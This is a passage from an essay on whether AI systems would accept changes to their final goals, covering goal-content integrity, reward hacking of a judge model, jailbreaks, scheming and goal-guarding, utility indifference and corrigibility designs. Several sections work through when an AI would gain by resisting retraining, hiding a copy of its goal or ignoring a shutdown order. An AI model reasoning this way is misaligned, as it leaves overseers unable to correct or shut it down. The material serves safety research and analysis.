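Much of this dispute comes from using "understand" for several different abilities. A system represents a value if it has a concept that separates cases roughly as people would. Its developers can use that concept to define a goal if they can locate or query it reliably enough. The system is motivated by the value if the value guides what it does, including when nobody is checking and when pursuing another goal would bring more reward.

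The evidence is strongest for representation. For example, Anthropic's researchers found emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. Pressman adds that large models trained separately often form similar concepts. By 2025, researchers could translate between different models' internal lists of numbers without any matched examples. This makes it less likely that a model's concept of happiness is alien and only matches ours in tests. But models can also share mistakes, particularly if they learn from the same text. Pressman also notes that systems with nearly the same picture of the world could still have very different goals.

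Pointing to a value is hard even when a model will answer any question in plain English. Suppose a model judges plans well and badly overrates only one in 10,000. A person who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such an error. A planner that searches ten million plans will encounter about 1,000. If even one of those overrated plans scores higher than every good plan, the planner will choose a bad plan. Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgement may therefore be enough for a developer who wants advice, but not for a successor goal that a superintelligence will pursue with all its ability.

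Pressman ran into a small version of this problem when he trained an AI agent using a language model that judged its work by answering yes-or-no questions. The agent learned to fill its output with the word "yes", which made the judge answer yes to anything. The judge model presumably contained the information that a page of yeses was not good work, but training rewarded the agent based on the judge's answer alone. The agent repeated the word only occasionally at first, and Pressman found that correcting such habits early could prevent them from growing into deliberate cheating. He compares early correction to a baby gate, since it gives developers time to teach the system something better but won't stop one that can plan well. He thinks developers also need to measure how hard a system can pursue a representation of a goal before the results differ from what they intended.

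The evidence that values motivate current systems is mixed. Barnett is right that language models usually act on what their users mean, and a model that understood instructions but was not inclined to follow them would be useless as a product. Yet in 2025 prompts known as jailbreaks could still get models to do things their training had taught them to refuse. Some jailbreaks give the model a false picture of the situation, which can fool a kind person too. Others use strings of characters that mean almost nothing to a reader. It is hard to regard a value as a final goal if such a string can override it, though a developer might still get good behaviour from the model by adding other safeguards.

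### Whether the period is still open

The period has clearly begun for today's language models. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives the model concepts of grief, fairness and wellbeing before developers train it to act as an agent.

Whether the period has ended depends on what counts as blocking a change. In the most basic sense it has not, because developers hold a model's files and can retrain or withdraw it without its agreement. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

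A system needs much less power to block a change of goals by concealment, as in Bostrom's "quiet subversion", than by force. For scaffolding, b is therefore the month in which the system can first deceive its programmers, which may come long before it could overpower them. Some language models have already shown measurable opposition to retraining, so that month may not be far off.

AI companies have one advantage over Bostrom's programmers, who had a single seed AI to work with. They train new models repeatedly, and each time they start again from pretraining, they get another early period in which the model has concepts but little ability to resist a change of goals. They could lose this advantage if they let AI systems do most of the training of their successors, because an older system with the wrong goals could interfere while the new one was easiest to change.

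The remaining unknown is d, the time developers need. An afternoon is enough to ask a model about happiness, but nobody knows how long it would take to check that its concept of happiness stays accurate under a superintelligent search, and to make the model act on that concept for its own sake. The period could have already begun and still end before they finish.

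## Would an agent resist having its final goals replaced?

A system that can block a change to its goals endangers scaffolding only if it would do so. Bostrom thought it might, because of goal-content integrity. Critics have questioned several steps of this argument, and some of their objections help accretion more than scaffolding.

### The argument step by step

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He thought a self-improving system would come to represent its goals as a utility function, and that almost all such systems would protect that function from modification, though he allowed that some would want to modify theirs.

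Bostrom developed the idea but avoided the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that a person feels and might resist. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble. Applied to the pi calculator, his argument has five premises:

1. The calculator has a final goal that extends into the future. It wants digits next year as well as today.
2. Its own future actions will affect how many digits there are.
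3. It will produce more digits in the future if it still wants them.
4. It understands these facts and knows that its programmers could change its goal.
5. It chooses its actions by the goals it has now.

If all five are true, the calculator has a reason to prevent the change, though other reasons could outweigh it. A calculator whose goal covered only today's digits would have no such reason, nor would one that expected another machine to produce every digit its goal required. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, an agent whose goal is certain to be achieved anyway gains nothing by keeping it.

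Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a software agent can copy itself and need not care which copy keeps running. The pi calculator might let its programmers delete it if an identical machine were about to take over, but might resist if they offered to keep it running with a new goal. A system's willingness to be shut down therefore wouldn't be evidence that it would accept a new goal.

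### When an agent might welcome new goals

Bostrom lists four factors that could lead an agent to deliberately change its final goals. The most useful factor for scaffolding is an agent's preference about its own goals, such as a final goal of becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. The scaffold goal of welcoming the programmers' guidance works similarly, as would a final goal of continuing to learn from people during accretion.

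An agent may also care what others want its goals to be. The calculator might accept the happiness goal because its programmers want it to. But Bostrom notes that an agent could just as well want to thwart those wishes. The programmers' wishes help only if they have already given the system some goodwill towards them, which is part of what they are trying to give it.

If others can see an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them. For example, it might get better deals by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting its partners verify the change. Programmers who could reliably read the calculator's goals might promise to have a separate computer calculate pi for a year if the calculator accepted the happiness goal. If they couldn't read its goals, the calculator would do better to pretend to accept. Being able to see an AI's goals could also matter during accretion,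 where teachers might give more freedom to one that had come to care about people.

The remaining factor is the storage and processing that a complicated utility function requires. To save on these, an agent may delete part of the function if that part is unlikely ever to make a difference. This might remove a scaffold goal that the system rarely uses, but it wouldn't put happiness in its place. Deletion could also damage values the system had acquired through scaffolding or accretion. For example, a system might delete what it had learned about the welfare of people in comas because it expected never to deal with anyone in a coma.

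### When resistance is worth the risk

Suppose that by the pi calculator's own measure, keeping its goal is worth 1,000. Accepting the happiness goal is worth 10, because people would enjoy a few digits now and then. Failed resistance is worth 0, because the programmers would delete the system. If p is its chance of success, resisting is worth

p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000p

The calculator resists only if 1,000p is greater than 10, which means that p must be greater than 1 in 100.

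The programmers can therefore get it to accept a goal it doesn't want. If slow hardware and frequent inspections keep its chance of success at 0.5%, resisting is worth 5 and accepting is worth 10. This protection ends if the system becomes more capable. If its chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every month, it is 0.8% after three months and 1.6% after four. The calculator acts on its own estimate of this chance, which may be wrong. An overconfident system might resist too early and fail, which would warn its programmers.

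The threshold also depends on what happens if the system accepts or fails. Let K be the value of keeping its goal, A the value of accepting the new one, and F the value of failed resistance. As long as K is greater than F, the system resists if

p > (A − F) / (K − F)

If the programmers promise that a separate computer will produce digits worth another 90, A rises to 100 and the threshold to 10%. But the threshold falls to zero if failure is no worse than acceptance. Suppose the calculator can hide a copy of its goal in a spare file without losing any digits. If the programmers find the copy, they delete it and install the happiness goal anyway, so the calculator still gets 10. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they miss the file makes hiding it worthwhile. Limits on a system's power therefore deter open resistance much better than they deter quiet subversion.

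In accretion, the agent's goals change a little at a time. Suppose 99 lessons would gradually turn the calculator's interest from pi to happiness, each lowering the outcome's value by 10 as judged by its original goals. If it considers only the next lesson, accepting is worth 990 instead of 1,000, so it would risk deletion only if it were more than 99% sure of success. After each lesson, it judges by slightly different goals, and the next one again looks like a small loss. But if it foresees all 99 lessons, it compares 1,000 with 10, so it would again risk deletion for any chance of success above 1%. It may also have mild ways to resist that nobody would delete it for, such as paying no attention. Gradual change is therefore safest with a system that doesn't plan far ahead and can't easily avoid its lessons.

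### Judging the future by present goals

These calculations assume that the agent scores the future by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this assumption formally by comparing three kinds of agent that can change their own utility functions. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have after the change. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge it by their current utility function, but the ignorant agent predicts the future as if the change would not affect its behaviour.

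In simplified notation, let P(w | old) be the probability of world w if the agent goes on acting on its old goal, and P(w | new) the probability if it acts on the new one. The agents then value a change of goals as follows:

- Hedonistic: Σ P(w | new) × U_new(w)
- Ignorant: Σ P(w | old) × U_old(w)
- Realistic: Σ P(w | new) × U_old(w)

Suppose the calculator can give itself a utility function that assigns a million to every possible world, so it never needs to do anything again. Keeping its present goal is worth 1,000. The hedonistic agent compares a million with 1,000 and makes the change. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop calculating, values that future at 0 and refuses. The ignorant agent expects to go on calculating either way, so it values both options at 1,000 and has no reason to prefer either.

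Everitt and colleagues' analysis therefore supports Omohundro's argument only for agents that judge the future by their present utility function and foresee how a change would alter their behaviour. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a related proof that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain in value will not change its utility function. Both results concern changes that agents make to themselves, so they don't prove that a realistic calculator would fight its programmers. It would have a reason to, though, because by the same comparison it would lose 990 if it accepted their goal.

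For scaffolding, the ignorant agent is the easiest to work with, since it doesn't object to the happiness goal. But it might damage its own goals by accident, so the programmers would want it to become realistic once they had replaced them. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could understand self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula, so designers might be able to build an agent that knows they plan to change its goal but gives this no weight.

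A hedonistic agent would be much less suitable. The programmers could make the happiness goal attractive to it by multiplying every score in the happiness function by a billion, which would not change which actions score highest. But after adopting the new goal, the agent would have the same reason as before to switch to one that was even easier to satisfy.

Accretion could go wrong in a similar way, because a hedonistic agent would look for experiences that gave it easy goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls this "thinkful wishing", the converse of wishful thinking, as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides that she never wanted them. An AI that found human welfare hard to improve might come to care about something simpler. An ignorant agent would allow accretion to continue, but it would have no reason to end it once its values were good.

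### Whether it is irrational to give up a goal

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject a premise that Omohundro and Bostrom share. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon a final goal without being instrumentally irrational, since instrumental rationality requires only that it take suitable means to the goals it has. In one of their examples, Ronya has a goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and she gives up the goal that night. When she declines a slice on Tuesday, she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to do what it requires while she has it.

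Philosophers have a related debate about what instrumental rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a view on which someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. On this view, rationality doesn't always require her to keep the end. An objection is that these options don't seem equally rational, since changing a belief for convenience seems worse than giving up a goal.

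In the forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied with a case adapted from the paper. Marian wants a wall to be blue, and painting it will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic thought that if she decided not to press it, she would be irrational at that moment, because she would still want a blue wall and would know she had to keep the goal to get one.

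Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They answer that ensuring you will later lack the means to your goal is normally irrational, but not when the means you will lack is the goal itself. By the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of painting it. The critic replied that instrumental irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to your goal, rather than failing to get what you want. This reply seems right about Marian as described. On the first day she wants the wall to be blue the next day, whatever she wants by then, and she can see that her choice will prevent it.

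Southan added in the discussion that the argument doesn't predict what an AI would do, and that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. Programmers whose AI has the goal of calculating pi need to know whether it will resist a change to that goal, and it might resist even if rationality didn't require it to. A commenter said that some agents might care about an outcome as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would probably resist any change that made them stop caring. Southan found it plausible that AIs would have such preferences, but noted that this depends on assumptions about what AIs will be like, whereas Bostrom's argument was meant to cover even very alien minds.

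For scaffolding, the timing argument therefore shows at most that a rational calculator could accept the happiness goal. It doesn't give the programmers a way to make the calculator accept it. They could build an agent that always judged each event by the goals it had at the time of the event, but the same commenter pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does.

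Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting that she will value it for its own sake. Few people would call her irrational. But he suggests that she may already have a final goal that the change serves, such as becoming a parent or the kind of person who cares about someone else. An AI undergoing accretion would accept new values for the same reason only if it already had such a goal.

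### Goals that are too complex to write down

An agent can defend a goal only if it has some idea of what the goal is. Petersen argued in his 2016 paper that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague for programmers to specify fully in advance. They would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they snap in use. The machine would have to work out many of these details itself.

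It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal by another standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen answers that the standard could be coherence, which is too formal to be a goal. The machine would look for the version of its goal that best fits its other aims and its beliefs about the world, much as people do when they work out what they really want.

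Petersen then used goal-content integrity to argue that such a machine might become ethical. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software that can split and copy itself has no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that inherits its goals. Petersen thought the same continuity extended backwards to the machine's designers. The paperclip maximiser would see that they had built it to serve their own goals, and that they wanted clips to hold paper. It would see no sharp line between their goals and other people's either, so it would look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thought this was plausibly what ethical reasoning is. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

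The appeal to the designers' intentions seems to be the weakest step in the argument. A woman may learn that her parents had her so that someone would take over the family bakery. She can understand their purpose perfectly and still prefer to be a dentist. A machine could likewise treat its designers' intentions as a fact about its history that gives it no reason to act.

The argument is of little use for scaffolding, where programmers need to replace simple goals such as calculating pi. It is more useful for accretion, since an AI whose values are still forming doesn't yet have a settled goal to defend. While it is unsure what it values, it may have reason to listen to its teachers. How long that lasts depends on how it makes its goals more specific, and its designers would have to build a process that kept giving weight to what people meant.

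### Agents that do not maximise anything

The forum post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that shoots a laser at anything that appears blue. The robot only follows its program, though an observer might say that it wants to minimise the amount of blue in the world. If a programmer changed "blue" to "red" in the code, the robot would do nothing to stop her, because it never compares a future in which it shoots blue things with one in which it doesn't.

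Programmers could replace the goal of a robot like this whenever they liked, but the robot has no idea what happiness is. Scaffolding needs a system that can represent human happiness but is as indifferent to its own future as the robot is. Judging from language models, this may be possible early in training. In accretion, a system could also acquire new responses without resisting, but until it could plan how to achieve goals, these responses would be more like habits than final goals.

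Other agents have goals but won't do just anything to achieve them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help agents achieve many different goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The pi calculator might also value honesty. If it counted deceiving its programmers as a loss of 2,000, hiding a copy of its goal would be worth −1,000 even if it was certain to succeed. It would therefore accept the happiness goal, which is worth 10.

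Thorstad mainly asks whether AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that showing power would be useful to them is far from enough to establish that they would. But scaffolding could fail because of something much smaller, such as an AI hiding one file. People who would never rob a bank still lie to protect things they care about. His argument is therefore more reassuring about whether an AI would seize control of the world than about whether it would let its programmers replace its goals.

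Accretion may benefit more from an agent with several goals, because the agent's teachers can choose which values to encourage first. If an AI came to value honesty before it understood how to deceive its teachers, it would have its own reason not to pretend it had learned later lessons. But it might also protect an early value that they later wanted to correct.

### Whether a defended goal would survive training

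An agent might try to protect its goal and fail. If programmers overwrite the pi calculator's only utility function, the old goal is gone. But developers usually change a neural network by training it further, and the network's behavior during training affects how it changes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what he called the goal-guarding hypothesis, the idea that an AI could keep its goals by behaving exactly as its trainers wanted.

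Suppose a network wants to calculate digits of pi, and its developers reward it for making people happy. It reasons that if it makes people happy now, they will release it with its goal intact and it can calculate pi then. It earns full reward, so its developers see nothing to correct. But a method like REINFORCE adjusts the network whenever it receives reward, even if its behaviour is already good. This could strengthen a direct habit of helping people until the reasoning about pi no longer had any influence.

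Carlsmith considers several ways in which goal-guarding could fail. A network's goals may not be neatly separate from the rest of its thinking, so training that improves its performance could also change its goals. Its goals might also drift. A network whose hidden goal was prime numbers would have the same reason to make people happy during training as one whose hidden goal was digits of pi, so the rewards would not prevent a change from one goal to the other. The developers could end up with a network that had lost its original goal but still hadn't acquired the goal of making people happy.

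If the network understood this, it would have less to gain by pretending. It might still pretend, because it could lose very little by doing so and even a partly altered goal might lead it to calculate many digits of pi later. So when scaffolding uses training to replace a goal, the old goal could survive or change into something nobody intended.

In accretion, if goal-guarding failed, an AI's values could keep changing after it had tried to seal them. That would help if the AI had tried to seal them too early, but it would also make good values harder to preserve. In Turner's plan for an AI that wants diamonds, for example, more training could wear away the AI's interest in diamonds even though it was trying to keep that interest.

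## Designs meant to make an agent accept new goals

Programmers would be safer if an agent never tried to protect its goals. One way to arrange this is to give the agent Bostrom's scaffold goal of welcoming guidance. The alternative he mentions in an endnote is utility indifference, which corrects an agent's utility function so that the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a change of goals. A third approach, value learning, avoids the need to change the agent's goals.

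### Compensating the agent for its old goal

Utility indifference began as a way to make an AI ignore a bomb. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that it valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with its plan. The AI would then probably leave the detonator alone, because taking control of it would complicate the plan.

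Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adapted the method to a change of goals. Let U1 be the old utility function and U2 the new one. After the change, the agent scores each world w by

U2(w) + k, where k = E(U1 | goal stays) − E(U2 | goal changes)

and E is the score the agent expects. The constant k makes up for whatever it would otherwise lose.

Suppose the pi calculator expects 1,000 from its old goal if it keeps it, and 400 from the happiness goal, measured on that goal's own scale. The constant is then 600. If the programmers change the goal, the calculator expects 400 + 600 = 1,000, which is what it expects if they don't. It gains nothing by persuading them to wait or by hurrying them. After the change, the 600 doesn't affect its choices, because it is added to the value of every world.

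The constant has to change with the old goal's prospects. If the programmers fixed it at 600 and the calculator then found enough spare computers to raise those prospects to 5,000, accepting the change would still be worth only 1,000, and the calculator would resist. LessWrong's reference page *utility indifference* points out that programmers can't balance the two goals by hand, because they can't foresee the best plans open to the AI. In Armstrong's version, the agent calculates the constant when the change happens, so here it would be 4,600.

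To calculate the compensation, the agent must work out what score it would have expected if its goal had stayed the same. If the goal had no chance of staying the same, the calculation would involve dividing by zero. Armstrong therefore sends the programmers' signal through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The expected scores must also be finite, because no constant could compensate a calculator that expected to produce infinitely many digits.

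Programmers could apply this correction to a utility function too complicated for them to understand, which would be useful if a seed AI had rewritten its own. They also wouldn't have to give the AI a false belief, such as that nobody will ever change its goal, but the AI would still act much as if it had that belief. Suppose they plan to change the calculator's goal on Friday. On Monday it can either produce 100 digits at once or start building a machine that would produce 500 next month. It builds the machine, although by next month it won't want the digits.

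The method also works for a series of changes, as in associative value accretion. Each lesson that altered the agent's values would come with its own constant, so the agent would never have a reason to end its lessons early or to seek them out. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning, but the agent would then no longer be indifferent.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

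An indifferent agent neither resists its programmers nor helps them. Suppose the cable that carries new goals to the calculator works loose, and repairing it would use up 1 unit. If the calculator repairs the cable, it expects 999 whether or not its goal changes, because the constant falls to 599. If it does nothing, it expects 1,000 either way, so it leaves the cable loose. It wouldn't give up 1 unit to cut the cable, but it might take the cable apart if it had a use for the copper. Armstrong acknowledged that an indifferent AI might dismantle a shutdown device for raw materials.

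The calculator also gives no weight to how well it will do at its next goal. Suppose that on Thursday it can gain 1 unit by taking over a hospital's computers, and that doing so would cut its later score on the happiness goal from 400 to 0. The constant would rise to 1,001, so the total would be 1,001 instead of 1,000, and the calculator would take over the computers. Armstrong accepted that this might be undesirable, but he thought indifference required it. If the agent cared in advance about how well its new goal would go, it would have a reason to influence the change.

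Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed these problems formally. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those responsible for it. Armstrong was one of the paper's four authors. They studied an agent with a shutdown button, as a small model of correction in general, and looked for a utility function that would meet five conditions:

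1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent will make sacrifices to lower the chance that its shutdown button is pressed if the reward is too low, and to raise that chance if the reward is too high. If the reward is too high, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful so that its programmers would press it.

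Utility indifference does better, because the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and until then acts exactly like an agent that expects nobody to press it. But Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up anything, however small, to make sure that the systems it builds can also be shut down. In their example, an agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. If software that stops the machines when someone presses the button would take slightly longer to write, the agent won't write it, even if runaway machinery would be a disaster under its shutdown goal.

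This is a serious weakness for scaffolding, because a seed AI is supposed to redesign itself. On Wednesday the calculator might build a helper that has the goal of calculating pi but no mechanism for changing that goal. If the programmers changed the calculator's goal on Friday, the calculator would not resist, but the helper would keep calculating pi.

Soares and colleagues also found that an indifferent agent may try to "manage the news". Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays untouched only after heads, so the agent's expected score if the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction makes shutdown worth the same amount, so building the arm appears to be worth 10, and the agent builds it. Similarly, the pi calculator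 might arrange for its programmers to replace its goal whenever its calculations went badly.

They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. The agent's neglect of shutdown in new systems seemed harder to fix, because the balancing that makes the agent indifferent also causes this neglect.

Soares and colleagues also objected to Bostrom's kind of guidance goal. If an agent wants something its programmers don't, and loses points for deceiving them, it still has a reason to search for ways to mislead them that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They thought a well-designed agent would never begin the search. This is a strong argument against relying on a guidance goal in a superintelligence, but a weaker one against using it briefly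 in a seed AI.

### Later attempts to repair the design

Later researchers found that indifference also depends on the point from which the agent measures its loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined an agent whose compensation for shutting down equals what it would expect once it has reached the place where people can shut it down. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a machine learns what a person wants partly by observing her.) Such an agent may do better by never going there. For example, if the calculator expects 950 after it arrives at an inspection and 990 if it goes round it, it will go round. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would receive if it avoided shutdown, which would be 990 here.

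In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for ways to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the event. They describe a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, guessing correctly two times in three, and later works at the bar. It earns a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. People check 1% of the guests, and the robot loses 1 if they find that it made a mistake.

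Giving a wristband to a guest who looks too young is worth about 0.99 to the robot, because it can almost certainly sell her a drink later. Refusing is worth 0, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. A calculator that earned points for following whatever goal its programmers signed would have a similar incentive to influence which goal they signed.

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's solutions rewards the robot according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity documents. The robot can't change the answer to that question, so it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults. For the calculator, programmers could use the goal they would have signed if it had never tried to influence them. But they would lose direct control, because their hypothetical decision would count instead of their actual one.

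To avoid this, Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a reward for drinks that counts only when a person has checked the guest. The robot can't predict which guests people will check, so it has to treat every guest as if they might be checked. This leaves real people in control as long as the robot can't influence who they check. A seed AI that could identify the people doing the checks, or get them to check less often, would weaken that protection.

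Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claimed to have solved the problem of systems that neglect their own shutdown mechanisms. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop production, and a penalty of 2 for each one after that. It always gets a reward of 1 for each electric car. The agent can also use a tenth of its production capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

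In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any power to do so. In one set of runs, he stopped this by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. He therefore designed a safety layer that does this balancing automatically. According to his proofs, an agent with this layer meets all five conditions set out by Soares and colleagues and has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts.

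The proofs apply to a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and Holtman left open what happens when something is strong enough to break the safety features. His simulated agent also predicts its universe perfectly and never has to learn, unlike a seed AI. In a 2020 revision, he mentioned a case from his later work in which an agent meets all five conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

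A more recent design, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks the agent's goals instead of trying to balance them against one another. The agent has five utility functions. In order of priority, they cover deference to people, preserving people's access to the off switch, truthfulness, having a low impact on the world, and the agent's task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. The task's reward also has an upper limit, for the same reason that the pi calculator gets no credit beyond its first million digits.

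An agent like this should repair the loose cable, because people's access to it would matter more than any number of digits. Its designers would still have to define deference and truthfulness in a form the machine could use. The paper also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after someone hacks it, although a procedure can determine this for a limited number of steps. That might be enough for scaffolding, which would need the design to hold only until the programmers had replaced the goal.

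### Learning what a fixed goal requires

With value learning, the agent never has to accept a different final goal, because only its beliefs about the goal change. The agent in Bostrom's envelope example doesn't know at first what values the letter describes, but it can guess from other things people have written. Reducing suffering, for example, is more likely to be among those values than covering every lake with plastic bags.

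Bostrom gives a formula for how such an agent chooses. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action y is

Σ P(w | E, y) × [Σ U(w) × P(V(U) | w)]

The outer sum is the ordinary expected-utility sum over possible worlds w, with probabilities that also depend on the agent's evidence E. The inner sum runs over possible utility functions U. V is the criterion for the correct function, so V(U) might mean "U is what the letter describes". The agent scores each world with every candidate function, weights each score by the probability that the function is correct in that world, and takes the action with the highest total.

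Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the letter's instruction is to reduce suffering and a 20% chance that it is to raise returns to shareholders. A clinic would score 10 for reducing suffering and 0 for returns, and a factory would score the reverse. Opening the clinic has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and opening the factory has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Reading the letter first lowers the score by 1 but lets the agent make the right choice and score 9 in either case, so it reads the letter.

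The agent also has a reason to be careful before it knows what its goal is. Turning the planet into computers might help it with many possible goals, but would probably destroy what it is supposed to protect according to the letter. Bostrom compares the agent to a barge pulled in different directions by several tugboats. Each tugboat represents one hypothesis about the agent's goal, and pulls harder the more confident the agent is in that hypothesis. As evidence comes in, some tugboats weaken until one does nearly all the pulling.

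Goal-content integrity is much less of an obstacle here than in scaffolding, because the agent can learn about the letter without changing its goal of following it. But if the programmers define V badly, goal-content integrity will give the agent a reason to protect the bad definition.

Bostrom describes two ideas, which he calls half-baked, for avoiding a long definition. Paul Christiano proposed using the utility function a particular person would produce if she had unlimited computing power to help her think. The AI wouldn't have to simulate her exactly, since it could reason about what she would probably decide. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" would have the AI do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want, in the hope that some of them share our values. This approach would fail if every civilisation relied on it.

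A small mistake in the formula can also make the agent avoid learning. Armstrong imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask someone which is right. Suppose the formula bases the probability that a utility function is correct on the agent's current evidence, instead of on the world it ends up in. The agent then uses its present mixture of values to judge what it will do after hearing the answer. Under this formula, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. With the correct formula, asking is worth 2.

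Even the correct formula isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that the person will tell it to bake cakes, asking is worth 1, because it can make only one cake. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent can cause three deaths and would still see a 50% chance that deaths are good, so it would prefer not to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is to require that the agent can't expect any of its own actions to shift its beliefs about value in a particular direction. If the agent knows what it would be told about value, it should already believe it. This has to hold whatever other facts the agent might learn, or the agent could still avoid hearing a statement such as "the right choice is the harder one". Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that met this requirement.

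### When a value learner stops listening

Value learners have a reason to listen to people only while people can tell them something useful. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 10 if the agent has understood human values correctly and −100 if it hasn't. The programmers tell it to stop, and stopping is worth 0. If it takes their objection into account and still thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood those values, continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it stops. If it has studied people for years and puts that chance at 5% even after considering the objection, continuing is worth 4.5, so it ignores the programmers.

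Ignoring its programmers would do little harm if the agent were right, since it would be doing what they wanted overall. But it could be just as confident if they had defined the criterion badly. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it has no doubts about the criterion itself, so it still resists when they try to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

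Yudkowsky's design for a "friendly" AI, as Bostrom describes it, has a related weakness. The programmers give the AI hypotheses about friendliness, such as that misleading the programmers is unfriendly, which it initially considers very likely. The AI should also work out what they meant when they explain something badly, so that a typing error doesn't become part of its values. Bostrom notes that a rational AI would trust the hypotheses at least as long as it thought the programmers knew more than it did. Once it stopped thinking so, it might treat an order to stop as another mistake to correct.

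In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list value learning and corrigibility as separate open problems. Holtman suggests combining them by adding his safety layer to a learning agent as an emergency stop. This seems sensible, because the stop would be most useful when the agent had become confident about the wrong thing. Holtman also warns that a learning agent may manipulate people into giving it feedback that removes limits on what it can do, so the stop would have to work before that happened.

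### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Developers of today's language models can't easily use these formulas, because the models have no known utility function to edit. Anthropic instead uses ordinary English to describe the attitudes it wants Claude to have. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, it asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way, try to escape its developers' control, or resist retraining or shutdown. If oversight conflicts with Claude's broader ethical judgement, oversight generally comes first.

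Anthropic's main reason is that its training methods are imperfect. A model could have mistaken values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct them. Anthropic also wants Claude to accept correction even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The value learner in the earlier example stopped accepting correction once it thought it had only a 5% chance of being wrong. A model that had fully adopted the constitution would still stop when told to, even if it were that confident.

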